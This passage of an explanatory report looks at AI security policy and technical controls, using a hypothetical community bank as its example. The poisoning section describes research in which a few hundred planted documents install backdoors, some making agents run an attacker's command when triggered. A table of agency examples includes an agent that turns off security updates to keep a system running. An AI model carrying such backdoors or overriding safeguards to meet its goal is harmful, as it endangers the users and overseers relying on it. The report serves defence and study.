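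Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's traffic kept growing. In the week ending 22 November, six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), which warned against treating this as global market share. But closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the money spent on the platform, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reported that in July only 6.1% of the AI-buying businesses in one set of US spending data paid for any platform of this kind. Bavisi was right that many American developers use models that a domestic scheme would miss, but the 45% figure applies to only one platform.

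### Adopting standards before the law requires it

Bavisi's alternative to regulation was EC-Council's own Adopt. Defend. Govern. framework. EC-Council (2026) launched it on 28 May, five days before the order, so the framework was not a response to the order. "Adopt" covers business aims and staff readiness, "Defend" covers attacks such as data poisoning, and "Govern" covers oversight and audit. The framework sets twelve minimum controls and maps each to existing texts, including the EU AI Act and NIST's framework for managing AI risk. Any organisation can use it without a licence fee, and a free self-assessment tool turns a company's answers into a list of priorities.

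Our bank could use that list to prepare for a state examiner, but nobody outside the bank would check its answers. Only the organisation that adopts the minimum controls can enforce them, although EC-Council calls them "enforceable". Bavisi said that AI leaders from SAP and IBM, among other companies, helped to write the framework. Neither company appears in the launch announcement, though its list of contributors' employers is not exhaustive. An employee's contribution does not commit the employer to following the framework.

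In *What the new AI executive order means for private-sector security teams*, the cyber-insurance company Resilience argues that companies should act early because voluntary guidance tends to appear in procurement standards and industry rules within 12 to 24 months, and those that wait will have to catch up under a deadline. It recommends listing every AI tool and the data it can reach, following CISA's directives and writing a response plan for AI incidents.

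Resilience says the pattern is documented but gives no examples. For companies that sell to the government, the prediction may even be too cautious, since FedRAMP announced mandatory rules for cloud providers six days after CISA's June directive. By contrast, federal banking regulators left generative and agentic AI out of the revised guidance they issued in April. A bank that acted early only because it expected a federal rule would have guessed wrong, though a list of its AI tools would still be useful after a breach.

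The same split between adopters and doubters appeared a year earlier, when CISA, the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners issued guidance on protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use. In *From Guidance to Practice*, Booth welcomed the guidance on behalf of HackerOne, which organises outside researchers to look for flaws in clients' systems. Booth listed five themes from the guidance and matched each to a HackerOne service.

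Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, was less impressed. In CPO Magazine's *CISA, NSA, FBI Issue New Guidelines on AI Data Security*, he noted that the agencies had disclosed in a closing note that they used AI to develop the guidance, and wondered whether the data behind that AI had passed the integrity checks they recommend to everyone else. The question is fair but gives little reason to reject the advice, because engineers can judge a recommendation to sign or encrypt data on its merits, even if AI helped draft it. CPO Magazine itself made the more damaging criticism that developers of large language models cannot realistically follow the agencies' suggestion to screen all their training data for malicious material, although companies with smaller, specialised systems can.

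### Calls for enforcement

Few vendors asked for compulsory measures, and those that did were vague about them. Chris Boehm of Zero Networks, which sells tools that divide up networks to stop intruders moving through them, argued that a scheme without enforcement would lose its value before it began. A company has little reason to reveal its own model's weaknesses. Boehm cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which did not require anyone to share information, and said participation then steadily collapsed.

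Bernstein drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that the groups through which banks, energy companies and other industries exchange warnings have worked for years. The incentives in the two examples differ, because a bank loses little by warning other banks about a shared attacker, while a developer that reports a flaw in its own model may lose sales. Boehm's argument is therefore stronger for frontier developers, and Bernstein's is stronger for their customers.

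Justin Beals of Strike Graph wanted "clear, enforceable standards" and warned that removing safeguards without replacing them leaves companies and consumers with the risk. Beals cited Strike Graph's own research, in which 68% of compliance leaders rated predictable government policy as extremely important. This finding supports stable policy, which could also be voluntary if successive administrations left it alone.

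Rajeev Gupta of Cowbell, another cyber-insurance company, doubted that any agency had the staff to assess frontier models in 30 days. Gupta proposed a body that AI developers would fund and staff, and that the government would give the power to enforce. The proposal was based on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the nuclear industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident and which, according to Gupta, became stricter than the regulators. Gupta's proposal covers the companies that build frontier models and would not apply to our bank.

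Jess Hammond of Protegrity, which sells encryption and similar protection for sensitive data, said it was becoming clearer that regulation was necessary, but urged caution to avoid stifling progress. Hammond did not say what the regulation should require. The next day, Protegrity softened this position in the opening summary of *Frontier Model Security* (2026), which said regulation "may be necessary". Jay Martin of Blue Mantis, an IT services company, said the order must go further, but he was referring to privacy.

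None of the seventeen named an existing government standard that Congress should make binding. Politicians were more specific. In comments reproduced in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, Representative Lori Trahan called for AI companies to publish and follow security frameworks, submit to outside audits and answer to regulators with enforcement powers, but she limited these demands to the largest developers.

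### From models to data, code and interfaces

Ron Reiter, co-founder of Sentra, accepted that policy on AI models matters but said companies could not wait for it to solve "the data exposure problem". More capable models find weaknesses faster, including files that too many people can open and permissions that nobody has withdrawn. Reiter advised companies to find out what sensitive data they hold, where it is, who can reach it and how they use it.

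Suppose every employee at our bank has been able to open a folder of old loan applications for years, but it has caused no trouble because few people know it exists. If the bank then gives its staff an AI assistant that searches everything they have permission to read, a routine question about one customer could bring up somebody else's tax return. Stone (2026), writing for Concentric AI, another data-security company, described a similar leak in *What Security Leaders Should Take from the New U.S. AI Policy Framework*. An employee gives an AI tool one document, the tool also takes in a confidential memo from the same folder, and parts of the memo surface weeks later without setting off an alarm, because nobody has broken in.

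Stone, writing in April about a different White House document, gave almost the same advice as Reiter. The advice clearly did not depend on what either document said, though it could still be right.

Other speakers focused on risks beyond the model itself. Craig Riddell, also of Wallarm, emphasised APIs, agents and workflows, and worried that model reviews would become a compliance exercise. Bill Robbins of Menlo Security pointed out that a test before release cannot capture what an agent does once it has logged in to a company's systems. John Walsh of IGEL said the place to reduce risk was the endpoint, meaning the laptop or terminal where people work. Robbins has the strongest case of the three, because an agent's behaviour depends on the tools and records that its owner connects to it.

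Javed Hasan, chief executive of Lineaje, wanted companies to trace the origin of their code and repair it continuously, because AI now produces software faster than security teams can check where it came from or what is hidden in it. He said the standard should be "to reach zero vulnerabilities".

Companies cannot meet this requirement for software in general. A clean scan shows only that the scanner found no flaw it could recognise, and a researcher may discover a new one soon afterwards. Rice's theorem, a mathematical result from the 1950s, shows that no general method can correctly decide for every possible program whether it behaves as intended. Engineers can prove that particular programs match a specification, but the specification may omit an attack.

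Even known flaws are hard to eliminate. Devin Maguire of Cycode, which sells tools for managing flaws in code, said that companies struggle less with finding flaws than with deciding which ones matter and fixing those before attackers use them. Megan Stifel, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction*, similarly doubted that early access to new models would make organisations patch faster. CISA's June directive ranks flaws by risk, which implies that agencies cannot fix them all at once.

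A workable version of Hasan's standard would require companies to fix every serious known flaw by a deadline. Like CISA's directive, it would still leave AI agents open to manipulation.

### What larger companies told the government

Several large companies had given the government more formal advice before the order. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) invited comments in January. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises more than 80 replies. The most common recommendation was to combine three controls: least privilege (giving each program only the access its task requires), isolation, and supervision of agents while they run. Its supporters included Palo Alto Networks, Splunk and Red Hat. Respondents also broadly agreed that NIST's digital identity guidelines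 are a good foundation but do not yet cover agents adequately.

The Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked for "clear, well-designed security guidance" in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), arguing that the field is young and agents are hard to evaluate. TechNet, a network of technology executives, urged NIST to take a risk-based approach.

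CrowdStrike (2026), one of the largest security vendors, also replied, and it commented on at least three other federal proposals. It told the White House science office that it appreciated the administration's pro-innovation policy. In a separate submission to NIST on agents' identities, it called detailed identity controls essential and cited a page about how its own product secures agents.

Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, reported for NIST that commenters wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help companies share information and promote standards. Their abstract does not list setting binding rules among these roles, probably partly because NIST is not a regulator and had asked mainly technical questions. A company that favoured binding rules would have had little reason to argue for them there.

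### The advice and the products

Most of the advice leads towards something the adviser sells.

| Company | Main business | What its representative recommended |
|---|---|---|
| EC-Council | Training and certification | Adopt its free framework voluntarily |
| Wallarm | API security | Secure APIs, agents and workflows |
| Lineaje | Tracing and repairing software components | Trace code and remove its flaws |
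| Sentra | Finding and classifying sensitive data | Find sensitive data and control access to it |
| Menlo Security | Browser security | Control agents while they operate |
| Cycode | Managing flaws in code | Organise and automate repairs |
| IGEL | Operating system for endpoints | Restrict what endpoints can store and run |
| HackerOne | Outside security testing | Test AI systems and disclose flaws |
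| CrowdStrike | Security platform, including identity protection | Give agents detailed identity controls |
| Strike Graph | Compliance software | Set clear, enforceable standards |
| Cowbell | Cyber insurance | Create an industry body with government enforcement |
| Zero Networks | Network segmentation | Add enforcement |

The match is weaker in the last two rows, because neither proposal would obviously sell more insurance or network tools, although stricter rules tend to increase security spending generally. EC-Council's commercial interest is easy to miss because its framework is free. The company launched it with three paid certifications, and SiliconANGLE (2026) had reported in February that the framework was the basis for the largest expansion of EC-Council's products in its 25-year history.

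A vendor's commercial interest helps explain why it chose one problem over another, but the problem may be real either way. People who believe exposed data is dangerous are more likely to start a data-security company, and the customers who then call them have exposed data. Reiter has probably seen more improperly shared folders than most officials. Agreement from people with nothing to sell is better evidence that a problem is real. CISA, the NSA and the FBI devoted a whole document to data security, and Stifel has no repair tool to promote but shares Maguire's doubts about patching.

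Claims about urgency deserve more suspicion, because they push customers to buy soon and are hard to check. EC-Council's announcement cites only "industry findings" for its claim that 78% of executives lack confidence that they would pass an AI governance audit within 90 days. Resilience's figure of 12 to 24 months is similarly hard to check.

The conflict of interest is clearest in what vendors leave out. The 2025 guidance also recommends quantum-resistant encryption, certified storage, masking of personal details and secure deletion, but Booth mentions none of these in his account for HackerOne. None of the seventeen people who commented on the order suggested that a customer might delay an AI project or give a system less to do. Without buying anything, our bank could stop its agent from reading account records and let it answer only general questions. Customers would find it less useful,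 but a stranger could no longer trick it into revealing a balance.

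## Proving where AI data came from and that it is unchanged

The data-security guidance that HackerOne welcomed is the NSA's *AI Data Security* (May 2025). The NSA wrote it with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including military contractors, owners of national security systems, civilian federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators. Our community bank is therefore an intended reader, though much of the document is useful only to companies that train models.

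The agencies describe three risks. The first is in the data supply chain, the route by which data reaches an AI system. Bad data that enters anywhere along it can affect every model built on that data. The second is poisoned data, which somebody has deliberately altered to make the system misbehave. The third is data drift, in which the incoming data gradually stops resembling the training data. This can happen without an attacker, for instance when another system switches from miles to kilometres.

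Against these risks the agencies recommend ten practices.

| Practice | What the agencies ask for |
|---|---|
| 1. Source reliable data and track its provenance | Use authoritative sources and log the data's origin and its path through the system |
| 2. Maintain integrity in storage and transport | Use hashes to detect changes |
| 3. Sign trusted revisions | Sign the original, and have whoever changes it sign the new version |
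| 4. Use trusted infrastructure | Process data in isolated, protected computing environments |
| 5. Classify data and control access | Match the protection to the data's sensitivity |
| 6. Encrypt data | Cover data in storage, in transit and in use |
| 7. Store data securely | Use certified storage devices |
| 8. Protect privacy | Mask personal details, add statistical noise or train without pooling data |
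| 9. Delete data securely | Erase drives before reusing or discarding them |
| 10. Reassess risks | Repeat the assessment as threats change |

Practices 1 to 3 let somebody check later whether the data is still what it should be, while practices 4 to 9 mostly prevent unauthorised access.

### Hashes, manifests, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whether the file holds one line or a million. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code, so if today's hash matches last month's, the file has not changed.

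A hash alone is weak protection, because an intruder who can replace a file can often replace the hash stored beside it. A digital signature makes this harder because the signer creates it with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The format puts one signature over a manifest, which is a list of files and their hashes. The manifest also records each file's location, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. It can include datasets as well as a model's weights, the numbers the model has learned.

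Suppose our bank wants to train a small model further on the bank's own examples to answer routine customer messages. The bank protects its four data files as follows.

1. On Monday a data manager reviews the files, calculates their hashes and lists them in a manifest.
2. The manager signs the manifest with the bank's private key.
3. The manager logs the files' sources, the date, the manifest's hash and the signer's name.
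4. On Thursday, before loading any data, the training program checks the signature on the manifest and recalculates the four hashes.

But on Wednesday, an intruder replaces the phone number for reporting lost cards with a fraudster's. The table shows Thursday's results. The hashes are invented and cut to six characters.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash on Thursday | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
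| Branch hours | 7c19e2 | 7c19e2 | Match |
| Lost-card help | a4f083 | 1be96d | No match |
| Fees | 52d7b8 | 52d7b8 | Match |
| Sample messages | e80a41 | e80a41 | Match |

The signature check passes because the intruder did not change the manifest, but the hash check on the lost-card file fails. When a database fails its check before training, the agencies advise aborting the run and auditing the whole database.

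If the intruder also edits the manifest to list 1be96d, all four hashes match, but the signature no longer matches the manifest, so the signature check fails. To get past both checks, the intruder must either steal the private key or change the phone number before Monday and hope the manager signs the file without noticing.

Data usually changes after somebody signs it. Staff remove duplicates, correct labels and mask names, and each step changes the hash. The agencies therefore want each lasting change stored as a new, documented entry in an append-only log, which people can add to but not rewrite. A common technique is to include each entry's hash in the next entry. If somebody later edits entry 12, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 13, which reveals the edit.

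An insider who controls the whole log could still rebuild it from entry 12 onwards, so someone else should hold a copy of the latest hash. According to *Sentry* (2025), the free signing system Sigstore keeps a log of signatures and signers' identities, which software checks when it verifies a file.

The log is most useful after something has gone wrong. If the bank discovers that one batch of sample messages was bad, it can find out who added the batch and which models were trained on it. Keeping everything for ever can conflict with a duty to delete customers' data, and the agencies accept that old data sometimes has to be deleted. The bank could delete the messages and keep their hashes, but then it could no longer examine the messages a model was trained on.

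### Bills of materials and content credentials

A provenance log helps the organisation that keeps it, but a customer needs something shorter. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, like the parts lists manufacturers have long kept for their products. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), the existing formats do not fully cover datasets and models. CISA's view in 2023 was that these inventories should include AI models and the data they depend on, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) recounts.

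In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, agreed on the minimum contents of a bill of materials for AI. The bill has seven clusters, covering the bill itself, the system as a whole, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, the security measures and performance. The dataset cluster has ten elements, including a hash, the licence, the sensitivity of the data and its provenance, meaning who supplied it and how it was collected, cleaned or labelled.

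None of this is mandatory. The group also warned that a bill of materials does not improve security by itself and has to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners. France's agency, ANSSI, expects the list to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). In July, CISA and partners from about a dozen other countries issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which covers software in general.

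A bill of materials is only a statement by whoever wrote it. A reader can use a dataset's hash to check the dataset only if they have a copy, which a model's buyer usually does not. A bill of materials is more useful for tracing. If researchers find poisoned data in a public dataset, a bank with good bills of materials can search them and learn within minutes whether any of its models used that dataset.

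Content credentials attach a signed record of origin and edits to an individual file, usually a photograph, video or recording. C2PA, the industry coalition behind the format, extends them to training data in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. A dataset in one file can have a single credential containing its hash. For a dataset spread over many files, a top-level credential lists each file as an ingredient. An image file can contain its own credential, but existing machine-learning datasets are text or binary files that cannot hold one, so the record must be stored separately and can be lost. Credentials therefore suit a collection of cheque images better than the text used to train a language model.

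### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

The value of this record-keeping depends on how much harm an attacker can do through training data. Early research showed that getting bad data into public datasets was cheap. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied large image collections that were lists of web addresses. Some of the addresses had lapsed, so anyone could buy them and change what they showed. The NSA (2025), citing that work, put the price of effective poisoning at roughly $1,000, and in some cases $60. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), $60 was enough to poison 0.01% of the LAION-400M collection. Carlini's team also estimated that well-timed edits could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia.

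Hashes solve the problem of lapsed web addresses, because a downloader can discard any image that has changed since the curator listed it. They don't help with a false Wikipedia edit that was already on the page when it was hashed.

Researchers were less sure how much bad data an attacker needed. They had usually assumed a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an unrealistic amount for a large model. In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text.

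The documents were meant to install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Here, the intended behaviour was producing gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models.

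This finding undermines one remedy in the May guidance. The NSA and its partners had suggested adding clean data until it outnumbers a small set of poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues trained an existing chat model further on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. In another test, however, continued training on clean data alone slowly weakened the backdoor after the model had learned it.

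The team acknowledged that the study has limits. Gibberish is mostly a nuisance, and Anthropic said the result applies to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. The team also did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining, the initial training stage, would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

Two papers from 2026 tested this, with different results. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, first estimated how often text planted in websites' comment sections would reach a training set. Of the web pages they sampled, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the quality filters. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

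0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set, which is feasible with automation. But this estimate probably overstates the danger. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments contain far less poisoned text. Graf and colleagues also simulated the comments instead of posting them, and real sites may have spam defences that their method could not detect.

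Researchers trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text poisoned to favour one company over a rival. Poisoning 0.1% of the text raised the largest model's preference for that company by 19 percentage points. After further training on clean conversations, only 2.6 points of that increase remained. The smallest model kept more of the bias.

The second paper, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), found the opposite relationship with size. Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the models' pretraining text so that agents built from them would run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They then turned the models into agents using only clean data. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest agent (4 billion parameters) produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. Without a trigger, the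 agents almost never produced the command, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

The difference may come from what the two teams planted. A general preference for one company can fade when a model trains on thousands of ordinary conversations. Later training may do nothing to correct a backdoor, because the clean data doesn't contain the trigger.

In the experiment behind the 92.7% figure, 0.1% of the text was about half a million documents. With the less effective trigger, the attack's success fell from 20% of prompts to 1.4% when Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, though they tested this in only one training run. A few hundred documents can make a model produce gibberish, but there is no comparable evidence yet that so few can make an agent dangerous. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs because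 the attack succeeded more often on larger models, but they tested no model above 4 billion parameters.

The May guidance includes a rule of thumb that abrupt changes in a system's behaviour suggest an attack and gradual ones suggest drift. Backdoors also make this rule unreliable, because a backdoored model may show no change until somebody uses the trigger.

### What a valid signature leaves open

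A signature shows who vouched for a file and that the file has not changed since, but not that its contents are true or harmless. If our bank's manager signs a fee table with last year's prices, every check will pass and the model will learn the wrong fees.

Text from the open web poses a more basic problem because nobody has signed it. The agencies concede that web-crawled data has no trusted curator and no original version to hash. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check such data to avoid it, at least until better infrastructure exists. Frontier developers are unlikely to accept this advice, since web text makes up most of their models' training data.

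For developers who use it anyway, the agencies suggest trusting an item only when it appears on many different websites. This is reasonable for a picture and its caption, but weaker against someone who can post the same comment on thousands of sites. Graf and colleagues propose handling readers' comments separately from a page's main text and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. But if a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, filtering would have to be nearly perfect. Hu and colleagues also found that the poisoned text most like ordinary writing was harder to filter and more effective.

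A company that hashes a ten-year-old dataset with no earlier records can later prove that the data has not changed since it was hashed, but not what happened to the data in the ten years before.

Records are sparse even for recent models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, automatically generated bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. The documents averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness. All had the basic fields the format requires, but only 39% named any dataset.

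That sample left out models with 100 downloads or fewer. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found declared training datasets for only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on the same site. This share is probably lower because people mostly document the models that others use. Both figures overstate what a buyer can check, since a dataset's name does not identify the exact version or prove that the data is unchanged.

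A signature also stops being useful once somebody modifies the model. Google (2025) points out that one team usually trains a large model, another adapts it to a task and others build it into an application, so someone could tamper with it at each stage. People who run open models on their own computers tend to use compressed copies, often made by a third party. The original developer's signature does not cover the copy, and a third party can validly sign a copy it has tampered with.

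One remedy is to repeat the compression and check whether the result is identical. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the compression. Poor records were the main obstacle. In a trial on four collections, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files exactly after supplying two missing settings.

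### Cost and adoption

The tools for signing a finished model are free, and checking a signature takes one command once the software is installed. Liu and Tsai's results suggest that making compressed copies reproducible would also be easy. A single software setting gave identical files on all the computers they tested and worsened a standard measure of prediction error by only 0.06%.

Large suppliers have begun to sign their models. NVIDIA, the chip maker, signs models just before publishing them in its catalogue, and IBM publishes instructions for checking the signatures on its Granite models. OpenSSF, the foundation behind the signing format, has also worked on a signing prototype with Google's Kaggle, another site for sharing models. These examples show that signing is practical. However, signatures protect people only if someone checks them, and the examples don't show how many customers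 do.

The expensive part is likely to be recording provenance, meaning where millions of documents came from and what happened to each of them. Published figures on that cost are scarce. The work might take an afternoon for our bank's four files, but much of the information does not exist for the trillions of words a frontier developer has taken from the web.

### What a bank can check for itself

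Our bank rents its model, so it never has the model's files and cannot calculate their hashes. If it downloaded a signed open model instead, it could check more, but it still couldn't check the training data.

| Question | Rented model | Downloaded, signed model |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the developer's original files? | Trust the vendor | Check the signature and hashes |
| Has anyone altered a compressed copy? | Trust the vendor | Repeat the compression, if the records allow |
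| Which datasets trained the model? | Read the bill of materials, if there is one | The same |
| Was the training data free of poison? | Trust the developer | Trust the developer |
| Are the bank's own documents unchanged? | Check them against a signed manifest | The same |

A small bank would rarely download a model just to check a signature, because doing so would bring other work, such as running and patching the servers. It gains more from protecting its own documents, which it can do without the vendor's cooperation. An attacker who wants the bank's customers to call a false number would find it much easier to alter one help page than to poison a frontier model.

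The agencies advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's systems are free from "known compromised data". The word "known" makes this assurance considerably weaker, because a developer that has never checked its training data for poisoning can honestly sign. The agencies also say that developers should ideally disclose their filtering methods and provide test results, which would be more informative, but a small bank has little power to insist on any of these.

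A model could test well and still have a backdoor whose trigger nobody has thought to try. Hu and colleagues therefore consider checking an agent's actions before they run more practical than relying on clean training data.

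## Limiting and monitoring what AI systems can reach

A bank that cannot rule out a hidden backdoor in its rented model can still limit what the model may read and do, and record its actions. These controls help whether a problem comes from poisoned training data, a manipulative customer or an ordinary mistake. Our community bank can also apply most of them to its own records without its vendor's help.

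### Six limits, from labels to credentials

Classification comes first, because a company cannot protect sensitive data it has not identified. Our bank might label branch hours as public, staff procedures as internal and account records as confidential. The NSA and its partners included classification among the ten practices in their 2025 guidance. They generally want an AI system's output to have the same classification as its input, so an assistant's summary of a confidential loan file would also be confidential.

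The bank then sets permissions. Under role-based access, what a person can open depends on their job, so every loan officer can open every loan file. Attribute-based access also depends on facts about the person, the record and the circumstances. A loan officer might be able to open a file only if the applicant uses that officer's branch and the application is still open. Such rules are tighter, but they go wrong when the facts are out of date, for instance if nobody updates the system after an officer changes branch.

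Most workplace assistants use retrieval, in which software searches the company's documents and adds relevant passages to the user's question before sending it to the model. The software should check the user's permissions during that search, so that the model never receives passages the user isn't allowed to read. Instructing the model not to reveal those passages is much weaker protection, because users can sometimes get a model to ignore its instructions. In our bank's customer-service agent, the account number for a look-up should come from the customer's login and not from the conversation, so that a customer who types somebody else's account number still gets only their own balance.

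Some tasks require a record but not every field in it. Masking hides a field or replaces it with a realistic false value, so developers can test a system without using real customers' details. Tokenisation replaces an account number with a random stand-in and keeps the real number in a separate, well-protected table. (These tokens are not the units of text that models process.) An AI agent can then instruct the card system to freeze "account T-4821" without handling the real number.

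Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. It protects the bank if a thief steals a disk or intercepts a message. It does little against a misused assistant, because the bank's systems decrypt records for any program that has permission to read them.

The last limit is to give each AI agent its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA, the NSA and other agencies co-wrote, recommends unique cryptographic keys for each agent and credentials that expire when the job is done. To answer one customer's question, our bank's agent might receive a credential that opens that customer's record for two minutes, so it would be useless to anyone who stole it an hour later. If five agents shared a permanent key, a thief could use it until somebody noticed, and the records would not show which agent it was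 stolen from.

### One powerful account or each user's own rights

The quickest way to connect an assistant to a company's files is to give it one account that can open everything. Anyone who can use the assistant may then be able to reach any file by asking the right question. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone uses a program's broader access to do what their own account doesn't allow. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives an agent broad power to change files so that it can install updates. A malicious employee outside the IT team asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying evidence that investigators might need.

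Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, shows users only the company data they already have permission to view, according to Microsoft's documentation, cited by John (2026) in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*. How much this helps depends on how carefully the company has set its permissions.

Suppose a payroll clerk needs 2,000 of a company's 500,000 sensitive files. Cyera's *Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* (2026) reports that a typical company has more than 23,000 sensitive files open to every employee. Cyera sells data-security software and has assessed hundreds of companies' Microsoft systems. If the same number of files are open at this company and the clerk needs none of them, the clerk could reach more than 25,000 sensitive files through an assistant.

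| How the assistant gets access | Sensitive files within the clerk's reach |
|---|---|
| One account that can open everything | 500,000 |
| The clerk's own rights, as they stand | 25,000 |
| The clerk's own rights, after the company closes the open files | 2,000 |

Inheriting the clerk's rights removes 95% of the exposure, but 92% of the remaining files are ones the clerk has no reason to see.

Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that companies had relied on the effort of searching by hand to deter curious employees, but agents "don't get frustrated or tired". He also said Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it, though the article gives no count.

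Companies can add another barrier by configuring Copilot to ignore any file or email with a confidential label, whoever is asking. In early 2026 this barrier failed when a coding error let Copilot Chat use labelled emails from users' Sent Items and Drafts folders (Office365ITPros, *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, 2026). Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft was still rolling out the fix on 10 February. The damage was probably small, because each user's permissions still applied and the emails came from the user's own folders. If the assistant had run on a single account with broad access, the same error could have exposed everyone's sent mail.

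### How a workplace assistant exposed Vercel

A leak at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for developers, shows the risk of an employee connecting an outside AI tool to a work account. According to Context's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee had signed up for Context's AI office suite and granted it "Allow All" permissions. The suite's agents could act in a user's other applications because Context held access tokens, digital keys that let one application act in another without the user's password.

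In March 2026 Context found an intruder in its cloud systems, shut down the affected systems and hired a forensic firm. Context learned only in April, after Vercel supplied information, that the intruder had probably also taken access tokens and had apparently used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, where Vercel keeps email and documents. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's account, moved from there into Vercel's systems and decrypted some of the settings that customers stored there. Developers often keep passwords and keys for other services in such settings.

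| What happened | Limit that could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| An employee gave an outside tool "Allow All" permissions | A rule that only an administrator can approve such access |
| The intruder used a stolen access token | A token that expires quickly and covers only a few actions |
| The intruder moved from the employee's account into internal systems | Narrower rights for that account and a fresh identity check |
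| The intruder read customers' stored settings | Treating every stored setting as sensitive by default |

The administrator's rule would have been the simplest remedy and stopped the attack earliest. Context said Vercel's configuration appeared to have let the employee grant these permissions across the company's workspace. Context has an interest in sharing the blame, but the token could hardly have given access to Vercel's workspace otherwise.

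Inherited rights gave no protection, because whoever held the token could use the access that the employee had granted. Vercel's systems could decrypt any setting that its owner had not marked as "sensitive", so encryption did not protect those values. Vercel told customers to treat them as exposed and replace them, and said it was introducing stronger defaults. It closed the incident on 16 October, six months after announcing it.

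### What the agencies advise about AI agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* came out on 30 April 2026, according to the NSA (2026), eleven days after Context's statement. Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote it for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry. It is guidance, so our bank doesn't have to follow it. The agencies sort the risks of AI agents into five categories.

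| Category | What can go wrong | An example from the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task requires | An intruder takes over a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's rights to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The company sets the system up badly | The system checks permissions only at start-up, so an intruder can use an approval that should have lapsed |
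| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a fact and others act on it |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | Several agents handle a payment that goes wrong, and scattered records hide which one erred |

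The agencies want the company to check permissions at every request. It should keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to any agent not on it. An agent should never be able to change its own privileges. If an agent passes a task to another agent, the permission should have an expiry time, and the company should be able to trace who granted which permissions.

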